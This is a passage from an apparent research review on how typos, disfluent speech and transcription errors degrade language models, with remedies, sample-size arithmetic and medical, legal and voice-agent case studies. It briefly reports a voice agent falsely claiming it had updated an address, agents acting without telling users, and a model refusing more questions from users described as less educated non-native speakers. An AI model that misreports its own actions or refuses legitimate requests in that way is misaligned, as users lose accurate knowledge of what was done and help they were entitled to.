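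The difference may also contain whatever the model uses to read misspelled words. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off neurons that responded to typos, accuracy fell on clean text as well. Messages that look careless but have no damaged words would therefore be safer to use. Researchers should also check that the model can still copy a question accurately after the change, and that a random change of the same size has no similar effect.

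Software bugs are another risk. Before their experiment with attention and content, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that their modified program gave exactly the same output as the original model when there was nothing to restore.

### How many questions a test needs

Most of these designs look for differences of a few points, and small samples can't detect them. For paired questions, the number needed is approximately:

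n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² ÷ d²

Here p is the share of questions whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and d is the net change in accuracy. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d (80% power). If 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, p is 0.15, d is 0.05, and the test needs about 470 pairs.

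| Net change | Answers that flip | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | about 115 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 470 |
| 5 points | 30% | about 940 |
| 2.5 points | 15% | about 1,880 |

When 15% of answers flip, a test on 100 problems can reliably detect only a change of about 11 points or more. The 164 problems in Hu and colleagues' thinking experiment would be enough to detect a change of about 8 points. Confirming the 1-point gap that remains in the worked example would take nearly 12,000 problems.

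Comparing two losses takes more questions than measuring one. To test whether restating reduces the loss by 5 points, researchers need four scores per question and, if the two losses vary independently, about 940 questions. Giving the same 100 problems to four models doesn't provide 400 independent questions, because a problem that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. In their test with irrelevant sentences, Zhu and colleagues allowed for this by treating all the results for each problem as a group.

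A model sometimes gives different answers to the same text. Running each version several times and averaging the results removes part of this randomness, so the experiment needs fewer questions.

### Questions without a right answer

A request for advice has no answer key. If a model gives different advice to a patient who writes "ive got a rahs on my arms, is it the new pills" than to one who spells everything correctly, the difference alone doesn't show whether either answer is worse.

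*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* hides the requests from the judge, which also hides the facts the judge needs to assess whether the advice suits the person. It would be better to give expert raters each reply with a standard, clean statement of the facts of the case, without telling them which version of the request produced the reply.

Language models are unreliable substitutes for experts here. Singh and colleagues asked three models to find medically relevant details added to the retellings. One found such additions in 23% of the clinician's versions, another in 38% and the third in 61%.

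Three physicians also disagreed about how realistic the same retellings were. Their agreement was no better than chance (−0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and rose only to 0.226 without one physician who had given every retelling the top score. Studies of advice therefore need several raters per reply and a clear definition of what makes a reply better.

Researchers can also compare the model's decisions with clinicians' to test whether the wording should change the advice at all. They could give the clean message to one group of clinicians and the careless one to another, and ask each group what the patient should do. Suppose the careless version moves 10% of patients to home care when a model decides but only 2% when clinicians do. Most of the model's shift would then be hard to defend as a reasonable reading of the message. If clinicians shifted just as much, the model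 might be making a sensible inference, or it might have learned the same prejudice they have. To tell which, researchers would need to know what was wrong with the patients.

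## Whether cleaning the input, warning the model or retraining it helps

Developers can try to protect a model from noisy input by cleaning the text, telling the model to expect mistakes, or training it on noisy examples. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on small models, and none reliably restores the lost accuracy. Some clean-ups do more harm than the noise did. These failures are also evidence about why noise lowers accuracy. If the main problem were that the text looks careless, tidying it should help even when some of the corrected words are wrong.

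### Correcting typed text

Zhu and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions with typos in 10% of the words. They corrected the text with a spell-checker, had the model rewrite it before answering (self-repair), or used a prompt that warned the model about the noise. The paper reports the share of lost accuracy that each remedy recovered, and the table converts these shares to correct answers out of 100.

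| | BoolQ, neighbouring key | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, neighbouring key | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Typos, no remedy | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spell-checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Self-repair | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |
| Warning prompt | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |

The spell-checker changed the score by four answers at most, which could easily be chance. Self-repair recovered half the points lost to neighbouring-key errors on GSM8K, but it made the results on BoolQ much worse because, according to the study, the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

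That is probably only part of the explanation. The answers are yes or no, so even a model without the passage should get about half of them right by guessing. A score of 13 suggests that many replies contained no usable answer, perhaps because the model returned the corrected text and stopped.

On a separate sample, a stronger rewriter, Llama-3.3-70B, raised accuracy in only one of four conditions. With neighbouring-key errors, BoolQ accuracy rose from 72% to 80%, about the same as on clean text (79%). Accuracy didn't change in the other three, and the whole loss of about 20 points on GSM8K remained. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the rewriter's ability isn't the problem. But three changes of exactly zero are odd, because real edits usually make at least a few wrong answers right and a few right answers wrong, and a model of that size should be able to correct "sehets". The paper doesn't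 report how many typos the rewriter fixed, so it is hard to tell what failed.

Correcting the spelling first did help a little in the GPT-3.5 experiment described earlier. Those questions were short, so the model had less text in which to introduce new errors.

### Why a wrong correction can be worse than a typo

Zhu and colleagues also built a repair program that is given only the mistyped text. It looks for words that are rare, that a small language model rates as improbable in context, or that split into unusually many tokens. It detected damaged words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81. F1 combines the share of flagged words that were damaged with the share of damaged words that were flagged.

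Fixing the flagged words was harder. The program replaced each one with the most common dictionary word within two single-letter changes, which restored the original 67% of the time. A version that allowed only one change restored it 70% of the time. At those rates, if each repair succeeds or fails independently, a question with four damaged words would be fully restored only about one time in four or five. The repairs did not clearly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of four models and two tests, and they clearly lowered it in one.

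Suppose Miguel's problem says "30 sehets on a pad". Both "sheets" and "sets" are within two changes of "sehets", and "sets" is the more common word, so a rule like this could produce "30 sets on a pad". The typo was at least recognizable as an error, and it contained all the letters of "sheets". The correction removes both clues, leaving the model with the same difficulty as when software writes "feet" for "heat".

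Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason their repairs didn't help, though they didn't measure the harm from wrong corrections separately. They also tried a cruder repair on another sample, and the result fits this explanation. The repair moved each suspicious word towards the nearest known word, and BoolQ accuracy fell from 83% to 65% with swapped letters and from 64% to 53% with neighbouring-key errors. They found that it had changed valid words in the passages.

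Damaged numbers are beyond the reach of any such program, because 41 typed for 14 contains no misspelling to detect.

The repaired text looked tidier, yet accuracy didn't rise, which slightly favours misreading over a learned shift. The evidence is weak because the wrong corrections may have cancelled out any benefit from the tidier look.

### Tidying up dictation

Hu and colleagues tested a heavy and a light rewrite to clean up their conversational questions. For the heavy rewrite, they told a model to make each question as short and direct as possible. The rewritten questions averaged 26 words, well under half the length of the conversational versions. For the light rewrite, they told it to remove fillers and repetition but keep the facts in order and the question at the end.

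The heavy rewrite did far more harm than leaving the spoken version alone, lowering accuracy on GSM8K by 26.3 points instead of 5.7. Changed questions explain only part of this. Among the 73% of heavy rewrites that passed the meaning check, the average relative loss over all six tests was still 14.9%, about twice the 7.0% loss from the untouched conversational version on the same basis. (Hu and colleagues give no adjusted figure for GSM8K alone.)

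Moving the question to the front explains little of the loss. When Hu and colleagues made only that change to the written problems, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.0 points. The rest of the loss presumably comes from compressing the facts, which can drop a condition or make it unclear what a number refers to.

The light rewrite did less harm but recovered little of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K was 6.6 points below the clean score with Qwen2.5-7B as the rewriter and 6.4 points below with Llama-3.1-8B. The two models produced identical rewrites for only 4.5% of questions, so the failure isn't specific to one model. Among questions that kept their meaning, the average loss over the six tests was 5.5% with Qwen's rewrites and 6.4% with Llama's, so rewriting recovered at most a fifth of the 7.0% loss. In the earlier test, deleting only the fillers recovered nothing.

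Both rewriters were small, and Hu and colleagues didn't test a commercial dictation tool, which may use a better rewriter. Rewriting can help with other kinds of text. In the medical study described earlier, models did better on patients' accounts after rewriting them as clinical cases. Those accounts contained a lot that was irrelevant to the diagnosis, whereas almost every detail in a school maths problem is needed to solve it, so any cut risks removing necessary information.

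### Models that delete too much

The safest way to clean a transcript is to delete the disfluencies and leave everything else alone. Teleki, Janjur and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones*, tested whether language models can do this. They used transcripts of phone conversations in which people had marked every disfluency, so there was exactly one correct result. For example, "I uh I mean the other driver was — was going through the red light" should become "The other driver was going through the red light". Their test, called DRES, uses two scores:

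Precision = disfluent words deleted ÷ all words deleted

Recall = disfluent words deleted ÷ all disfluent words

Suppose a 100-word transcript contains 10 disfluent words, and a model deletes 12 words, 8 of them disfluent. Its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. The model has also deleted four words that should have stayed, and if one of them is "not", the meaning of a sentence could be reversed.

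GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini struck a good balance between deleting too much and deleting too little. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and the reasoning versions of Phi-4, tended to delete fluent words along with the disfluent ones. Teleki and colleagues think this is because their training rewards extracting the meaning over preserving the wording. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family but still tended to err in the same direction. Cutting the transcripts into pieces of about four sentences consistently helped, even for models that can process far longer texts.

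DRES counts even a harmless rewording as an error. It also scores only the edited transcript and doesn't test whether a model then answers questions about it any worse.

### Training a model to clean transcripts

Speech recognisers don't remove all disfluencies themselves. When Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026), in *Mind the Pause*, transcribed Hindi, Bengali and Marathi conversations from YouTube, about 30% of the sentences still contained at least one. They trained a two-part system to remove them. A small model tags each word as fluent or disfluent, and a language model with 3 billion parameters then rewrites the sentence using those tags. During training, the language model also pays a penalty for repeating tagged words:

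Penalty = −log(1 − s)

Here s is the probability that the model gives to the tagged words at each step. The penalty is about 0.01 when s is 1% and 2.3 when s is 90%. When a speaker says a necessary word twice, like "was" in the crash example, the penalty may also make the model less likely to produce the one that should stay.

On real transcripts, the best version of the system beat GPT-4o in Hindi but not in Bengali or Marathi. Its BLEU scores against transcripts cleaned by people were 91.1 in Hindi, 75.9 in Bengali and 84.4 in Marathi. GPT-4o, given only two examples, scored 87.2, 79.6 and 86.9.

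Kumar and colleagues also measured how much disfluencies harm later tasks. Native speakers wrote 100 questions per language and rated two small models' answers from 1 to 5. Answers based on disfluent text scored 0.42 to 0.66 points lower, and translations from it lost 2.0 to 4.7 BLEU points. The most important claim for a builder is that the system's corrections recover most of this loss, but the paper reports scores only for fluent and disfluent text, not for corrected text.

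Human raters scored the corrected sentences higher than those from a simpler training method in all three languages. But the written instructions told raters to judge only fluency and ignore whether the meaning was accurate, so a corrected sentence that had lost a "not" could have received full marks if it read fluently.

### Disfluencies that do no harm

Removing every disfluency may also be unnecessary. In a 2023 study of self-corrections by Rohanian and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 63 out of 100 on fluent questions and 67 or 68 on questions where the speaker corrected themselves only to make the wording more exact. The researchers suggest that such corrections contain useful information. But each type had only 100 questions, so a gain of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance, and two of the three smaller models showed no consistent gain.

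Other self-corrections lowered scores much more. GPT-4 scored 46 when speakers changed their minds about what to ask and 48 when they replaced a wrong word. Correctly cleaning up these questions could therefore have raised scores by 15 points or more, at least with 2023 models.

That makes self-corrections the best target for cleaning, and models also remove them best. Teleki and colleagues found that models removed abandoned and repeated words well but often missed short interruptions such as "uh" and "you know". Leaving in an occasional "uh" probably matters much less than leaving both "Lent" and "Easter" in a question about one of them.

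### Corrections that use the audio

All of these clean-ups work from text alone, so they can only guess what a garbled word was. A speech recogniser can make a better guess while it still has the recording. In a method called shallow fusion, it combines how well the words match the sound with how likely they are as language:

Score = log P(words given the audio) + λ × log P(words)

λ sets how much weight the language model gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audio gives "feet down" a probability of 0.5 and "heat down" 0.4, while a language model trained on smart-home commands gives them 0.0001 and 0.01. With λ at 0.5, "heat down" scores higher, at −3.2 against −5.3, even though it matches the sound slightly less well. A word that doesn't fit the sound at all would have a very low first term, which limits how far the language model can move the transcript from what the person said.

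Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, surveyed five families of methods for improving transcripts. They rate fusion as highly robust and correction of a finished transcript as low to medium in robustness. These ratings are overall judgements, not the result of a single experiment. But fusion slows recognition, and developers using a closed recogniser may not be able to add it.

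### Warning the model

Warning the model is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't seem to work. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the warning prompt lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 points in all four conditions.

Jung and Choi tried a similar warning with their noisy Korean recordings. They added a note saying that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors, and asked the model to infer what the speaker had meant. These are the average scores over the seven noise levels:

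| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 79.1 | 78.9 |

The warning made almost no difference to the two larger models and lowered SOLAR's score by nearly 4 points. A warning can't restore a missing word, and it may lead a model to reinterpret words that were correct. At the lowest noise level, nearly all the characters were correct, so most of the text needed no reinterpretation.

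The result is also slight evidence against the learned-shift explanation. If a model put in less effort because the writer seemed careless, a note saying that software had made the mistakes might have restored some of that effort. It didn't, although the note didn't include a request for more thorough work.

Instructions can help when they specify a repair and the text still contains the information the model needs. In the earlier test with invisible characters, which left every letter of the problems intact, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before solving them worked.

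### Retraining on noisy text

Hu and colleagues tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to answer spoken questions as well as written ones. They collected its correct answers to clean questions, then trained it to give the same answers to the spoken versions. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers on top. These are the accuracies on questions held back from training:

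| Version of the model | Clean | Conversational | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Strong adaptation | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Mild adaptation | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |

Strong adaptation closed the gap between clean and conversational questions, but mostly by lowering the clean score, which fell 2.9 points while the conversational score rose 1.1. Mild adaptation nearly preserved the clean score but didn't improve the conversational one. Adding a penalty for attention to fillers, or one that pulled the model's hidden states towards those for clean text, made no real difference.

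The failure of light retraining is weak evidence that the model misreads spoken questions. If it already interpreted them correctly and only had a bad habit, a small adjustment might have been enough. The result comes from one model and a few training settings, so it doesn't show that light retraining can never work.

In older work, training on more examples worked better. Rohanian and colleagues trained T5 on questions with self-corrections. Its score on corrected mistakes rose from 62 with 4 training examples to 67 with 32. With all 7,182, the model improved sharply on both corrected mistakes and changes of mind. In the 2019 translation study, adding artificial misspellings to the training data also recovered part of the loss. Hu and colleagues cite MEDSAGE, a 2025 study of summarising medical conversations, as evidence that adding artificial transcription errors to the training data can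 partly protect a model.

Narrow training can badly damage a model's other abilities. When Teleki and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to delete disfluencies, its DRES score rose by 22 points, from the mid-70s to the mid-90s, but its score on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell by 0.35, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 35 percentage points. The trained model may have been repeating the maths problems instead of solving them, though the researchers didn't check this. Developers can avoid the problem by using one model to clean the transcript and another to answer. Anyone who retrains the answering model should also test it on clean questions.

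### Models that read letters or bytes

Another approach is to change how the model reads text. Some models process single characters or bytes, the small units in which computers store text, so "paoer" differs from "paper" by only one letter. A model that reads larger tokens may split the two words into entirely different pieces.

Zhu and colleagues consider this one of the most promising directions, along with varying how words split into tokens during training so that a model never depends on one split, but they tested neither. They argue that once a typo has broken up a word's tokens, the information needed to repair it is gone. That is true of a mistyped number, but "sehets" still has all the letters of "sheets". Ordinary models can also use those letters to some extent, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the earlier test with single-character tokens.

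Having the model read text letter by letter could therefore reduce the harm from misspellings. It wouldn't help with 41 typed instead of 14, or "feet" instead of "heat", because 41 is a real number and "feet" is a real word. It would also make texts several times longer for the model, which raises the cost of running it.

### What a builder can do now

The evidence is strongest against restructuring what people say. Hu and colleagues advise makers of dictation tools to remove disfluencies sparingly and leave the rest of the wording alone, including homophones. A tool that tidies the transcript should keep the original and the recording, so that a person or another model can check a doubtful word. It could also send the main model both transcripts, although none of these studies tested that.

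Ordinary software can enforce light editing that only deletes words. It can check that every word in the result appears in the original, in the same order, and use the original if the check fails. This would reject the heavy rewrite of Miguel's problem, which moves the question to the front. The check can't tell a harmless deletion from a harmful one, so the program should also reject any edit that removes a number, a name, a unit or a "not". Teleki and colleagues' results suggest using a non-reasoning model for the cleaning and giving it a few sentences at a time.

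Some errors will get through whatever the builder does, because the wrong word or number looks normal. The only reliable check is to ask the user, as clinicians do when they read an order back. Confirming every message would be tiresome, so it makes sense to ask only about details where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as a dose, a date or the name of the person being paid.

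## What this means for spoken use where mistakes cause harm

There is more evidence about medicine than about any other use where mistakes cause harm. A wrong dose in a medical record, for example, can injure a patient. Researchers have compared models with people reading the same cases, and have audited software that turns spoken consultations into written notes.

### When people and models read the same case

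*The MedPerturb Dataset*, from the same research group as the study in which dramatic or hesitant wording changed models' medical advice, also tests human readers. The researchers started with 200 cases. In half, they swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the text sound less certain or more dramatic. They turned the other half into conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and then into summaries of the patient's replies. Thirty-six medical students and four models, including GPT-4, decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or other resource.

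The researchers conclude that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style, but less sensitive to format. When the students were given summaries instead of the original descriptions, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests and other resources 20% less often. The models' overall recommendations hardly changed.

The evidence on style is weaker than it looks. The models almost never recommended home care and nearly always recommended tests, so the researchers measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other. This score is limited by how much the answers vary from patient to patient. For example, a model that recommends home care for 2% of patients and never changes its answer between versions would score only 0.14 bits, the maximum for answers that uniform. A student who recommends home care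 for 40% of patients and changes one answer in ten would score about 0.5 bits and so appear more stable than the model.

The students may have reacted reasonably to the summaries. The AI doctor might not have asked about every symptom, and the researchers suggest that the summaries may have left out or obscured relevant facts. The students also agreed with each other least on these cases. If facts were missing, the summaries themselves are dangerous, because a clinician who reads one may send a patient home without learning of a serious symptom.

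Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, tested how well models diagnose patients who ramble. They had a language model describe the same symptoms in three ways, from plain to very rambling, and did this 3,600 times. They trained three small models to name the illness using only the plain accounts.

| Patient's account | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
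| Plain | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Rambling | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Very rambling | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

These losses of 10 to 19 points on the most rambling accounts probably don't apply to chatbots, which are far larger than the models tested and have seen plenty of rambling text in training. The accounts also contained misleading details. In one description of psoriasis, the patient mentions hives, pollen and a new cat, which suggest an allergy, so a doctor might have misdiagnosed it too.

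### Words that nobody said

Transcription software can put false statements into a medical record even when the patient speaks clearly, because it sometimes writes text during silence. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, through OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described similar inventions to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024).

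Newer measurements mostly use recordings with no speech at all, where the correct transcript is empty.

| Recogniser | Source of the figure | Recordings for which it wrote text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Barański and colleagues, 2025 | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | A 2026 study of detecting invented text | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR | A 2026 study of whispered speech | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | The same study | 25.2% |
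| FunASR | The same study | 29.3% |

The first figure comes from *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the second from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and the others from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026). The two results for Whisper differ so much because the recordings differ. Even within one study, the rate on test recordings ranged from about 74% to 95% depending on the collection of sounds. None of these figures is an error rate for consultations, which are mostly speech, but they show that the problem persisted after the 2024 reports and isn't unique to Whisper. It may also spread, because developers have trained other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts.

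The system introduced in the same study of whispered speech learns to recognise when a sound is too unclear to transcribe. It wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise recordings.

### Notes that software writes during consultations

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then has a language model write the clinical note, which the clinician signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Some were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 of them. A language model searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each error that seemed important. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

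Many of the errors involved drugs or allergies:

- A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose.
- Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an allergy tablet.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies. The note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold it during a heart attack.

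Errors can also arise when a product writes the note, even if no speech was misheard. One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, so its errors must come from the writing stage. An error appeared in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the two products that received audio. The products differ in too many other ways for this gap to measure the harm from mishearing. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. The product that received transcripts and one of the others recorded the thumb splint as fitted, despite the correction.

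The figure of one note in three depends on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Two clinicians who checked some of the results upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine. This suggests that the strict standard missed real errors, or that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags.

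The products also had no access to patient records, which might have supplied names and dates that they invented. If invented names and dates are not counted, 24.8% of the notes had a failure.

Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from 50,123 consultations in a large US hospital system. Physicians left written comments on only 467 of them. Of the 390 comments about safety, 72 (18.5%) concerned medication errors such as wrong names or doses. These figures can't give an error rate, because 415 of the 470 physicians never commented, and some may have corrected mistakes without reporting them. In a separate survey, some physicians said the scribe reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening.

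### Small errors that reverse the meaning

Word error rate is a poor guide to harm in medicine too. Behling (2026) notes in *MedWER* that a transcript with 95% of its words right may still name the wrong drug. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians judge the risk from transcription errors, and the clinicians' judgements matched the word error rate poorly.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Beyond WER*, using 272 practice consultations in which actors played the patients. They added background noise, transcribed each version with Whisper and had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model write a structured note from each transcript. GPT-5.2 then compared the notes with facts that physicians had checked. It counted a note as unsafe if it contained a major error, such as a wrong number or a missing warning sign.

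With clean recordings, 13.6% of the notes were already unsafe. Mild steady noise, of the kind found in an office or cafeteria, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. With 272 pairs, a change that large is very unlikely to be chance. These are some of the errors behind it and the other noisy results:

| What the patient said | What the software wrote |
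|---|---|
| Intense pain "for the last two hours" | "for the last two days" |
| "I don't see that larger circular rash" | The same sentence without "don't" |
| Breathless after "3 or 4 flights of stairs" | "three or four steps" |
| A dull ache in the right ankle | The ache, plus "I take Metformin" |

Other people's voices did much more harm than steady noise, with about two-thirds of the notes unsafe even at the mildest level. The system's judgement of urgency mostly stayed the same in steady noise, so a clinic that checked only for changes in urgency would have missed most of the damage.

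### Legal questions from people without lawyers

About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer, according to Lou and Shin. The messages these people write often make the important fact hard to find.

Lou and Shin tested two features of such messages separately on 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam. They put a typo in every fourth, third or second word, or added 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on each side of the question. In another version, they put two scenery sentences between every sentence of the question. The three small OpenAI models generally did worse with typos and with irrelevant text, and their ranking changed in each experiment.

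If that result holds more widely, a legal charity shouldn't choose a model by its score on tidy exam questions. But a score on 100 questions is uncertain by about 5 points, so chance can change the ranking of models with similar ability. The typos were also far more frequent than in most people's writing. The irrelevant text, such as a mention of a mountain view, was probably too easy to ignore. A real tenant might mention an old quarrel with the landlord, which is harder to dismiss as irrelevant. The experiment used no writing by real people without lawyers, so it can't show how often they would get wrong advice.

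A wrong answer may also do more harm to them than to a lawyer, who is better placed to notice it.

### Voice agents that act before the speaker has finished

A voice agent can book a ticket or change a payment, so a misunderstanding can have consequences before anyone reads a transcript. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice agents on 100 recordings of 12 people making requests in their own words, with natural hesitations. The agents had to call the right software functions with the right details, such as a destination and a date. The table shows the share of requests each agent carried out correctly.

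| System | All requests | With fillers | With pauses | With self-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 62% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 62% | 44% | 47% |
| Whisper and GPT-4o | 45% | 45% | 44% | 18% |
| Grok | 43% | 48% | 33% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 41% | 33% | 35% |

The researchers conclude that self-corrections remain the hardest problem. This conclusion fits most of the systems but not GPT-Realtime, which handled self-corrections about as well as other requests. The percentages are consistent with a total of 17 recordings containing self-corrections, which would mean that GPT-Realtime got 10 right and the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o got 3. The researchers did not test fluent versions of the same requests, and some may have been harder for reasons other than the self-corrections.

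One recording shows how timing can cause the failure. The speaker asked for flights to Rome on June 1, then changed the request to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome more than two seconds before the speaker finished speaking. The cascade also searched for Rome, because Whisper had passed along the first part of the request before the correction.

This may explain why a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 99% of its accuracy on self-corrections in the earlier tests with synthetic speech, where the language model presumably received the whole question at once. A developer who tests an agent only on complete recordings could miss this failure.

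Some agents also act without telling the user. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, but it still called at least one function in 86% of those cases. In *τ-Voice*, by contrast, an agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything. In both cases, the user can't tell from the conversation what the system has done.

### Emergency calls and air traffic control

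None of these studies tested emergency calls or air traffic control, so we can't use their error rates to judge how safe a model would be in either. The closest study is τ-Voice, which simulated customers phoning about orders, flights and phone contracts, with telephone-quality sound and background noise. Its simulated callers were patient and had perfect memories, unlike someone reporting a fire.

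Even in these calls, checking the caller's identity was the most common obstacle. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out letter by letter, which blocked every later step. An emergency service has a similar problem with street names and less time to correct a mistake. Pilots and controllers use standard phrases and routinely repeat instructions back, which should make their speech easier to check, but radio noise and rare place names could make it harder to transcribe. Only tests on recordings from these settings can show which effect is larger.

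### Who bears the loss

An average error rate hides large differences between speakers. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) compared people with aphasia to healthy older people describing a picture. The table shows its average word error rates.

| Recogniser | People with aphasia | Healthy speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own | 24.5% | 12.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 38.4% | 25.0% |

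Error rates were higher for people with more severe aphasia. Whisper's rate for one speaker was 102%, and the researchers attribute the worst results to long omissions and invented text. But the choice of recogniser mattered as much as the disorder. The study's own system was about as accurate for people with aphasia as Whisper was for healthy speakers, so a clinic could greatly reduce errors by choosing its software carefully.

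Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invents more text for people who pause for longer, as many people with aphasia do. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that when people with dementia spoke, Whisper wrote nothing if they were too quiet and invented text if it couldn't recognize their speech. A voice agent may also treat a long pause as the end of a request and act on only part of it.

The evidence is mixed for people who stutter. Repeated sounds within words clearly lowered the accuracy of speech models in the tests described earlier, but in real recordings of children, accuracy didn't fall steadily as disfluency increased.

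The effect of an accent depends on the product. τ-Voice changed only the callers' accents on 114 retail tasks. The share of tasks completed fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's. The voices were synthetic, so real speakers might fare better or worse.

The problem is harder for people who mix languages. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes consultations that switch between languages, and clinicians who see so many patients that they can easily miss an error in a note. People who write in a second language may face two separate failures. Learners' grammar mistakes can make a sentence harder for a model to interpret, and Claude 3 Opus refused more questions when a biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker.

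The people whose speech causes the most errors may also find those errors hardest to correct. Someone with aphasia may struggle to follow a long spoken summary and say which part is wrong. A short written summary with one fact per line, or a call from a person, would probably serve them better.

### Safeguards against misreading

When a system might lose or change what someone said, it should repeat the critical details and wait for confirmation. In medicine, these include the drug, the dose, how often to take it, and anything the patient denies. The system should read back the exact instruction it is about to carry out, because it can repeat the transcript correctly and still act on something else. For numbers that sound alike, such as fifteen and fifty, reading out each digit ("one five milligrams") is safer.

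Jiang and colleagues tested an automatic check that requires a word-for-word quotation from the transcript for every critical detail in a note. A program deletes any quotation that isn't in the transcript and leaves the detail blank if no evidence remains. This reduced the number of unsafe notes in heavy noise but left many. The check can remove an allergy that the note-writing model invented, but it can't correct a transcription error such as "two days" for "two hours", because the wrong words are in the transcript too. To correct that, someone has to listen to the recording or ask the patient, which is a good reason to keep the audio until a clinician has approved the note.

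The software should also leave gaps where information is missing. The scribes Fox and colleagues studied invented missing names, and one recorded a patient whose name was inaudible as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. "Allergies: inaudible, please ask" would be much safer than a guess. Developers can't rely on a model to leave these gaps by itself. Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked information.

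An agent should also wait before doing anything it can't undo. If a speaker says Rome and then corrects it to Milan, having already searched for flights to Rome does little harm as long as the agent searches again, but having already bought the ticket is harmful.

### Safeguards against a learned shift

If a model understands a hesitant request but gives a worse answer to it, reading the request back to the speaker won't reveal the problem, because the read-back will be correct. The problem shows up only when you compare the model's answers to a clean and a noisy version of the same request.

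A hospital could run such an audit by taking a few hundred typical requests and writing a second version of each, with different typing or phrasing but the same facts. Clinicians would check the answers for missing warnings and questions without knowing which version each answer came from. The same reviewers should apply the same standard to both versions, because Fox and colleagues found that the reviewing standard can change an error count severalfold. The difference between the two error rates will usually be more informative than either rate alone.

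| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back critical details | Words that the system misheard or misread | A poor answer to a correctly understood request |
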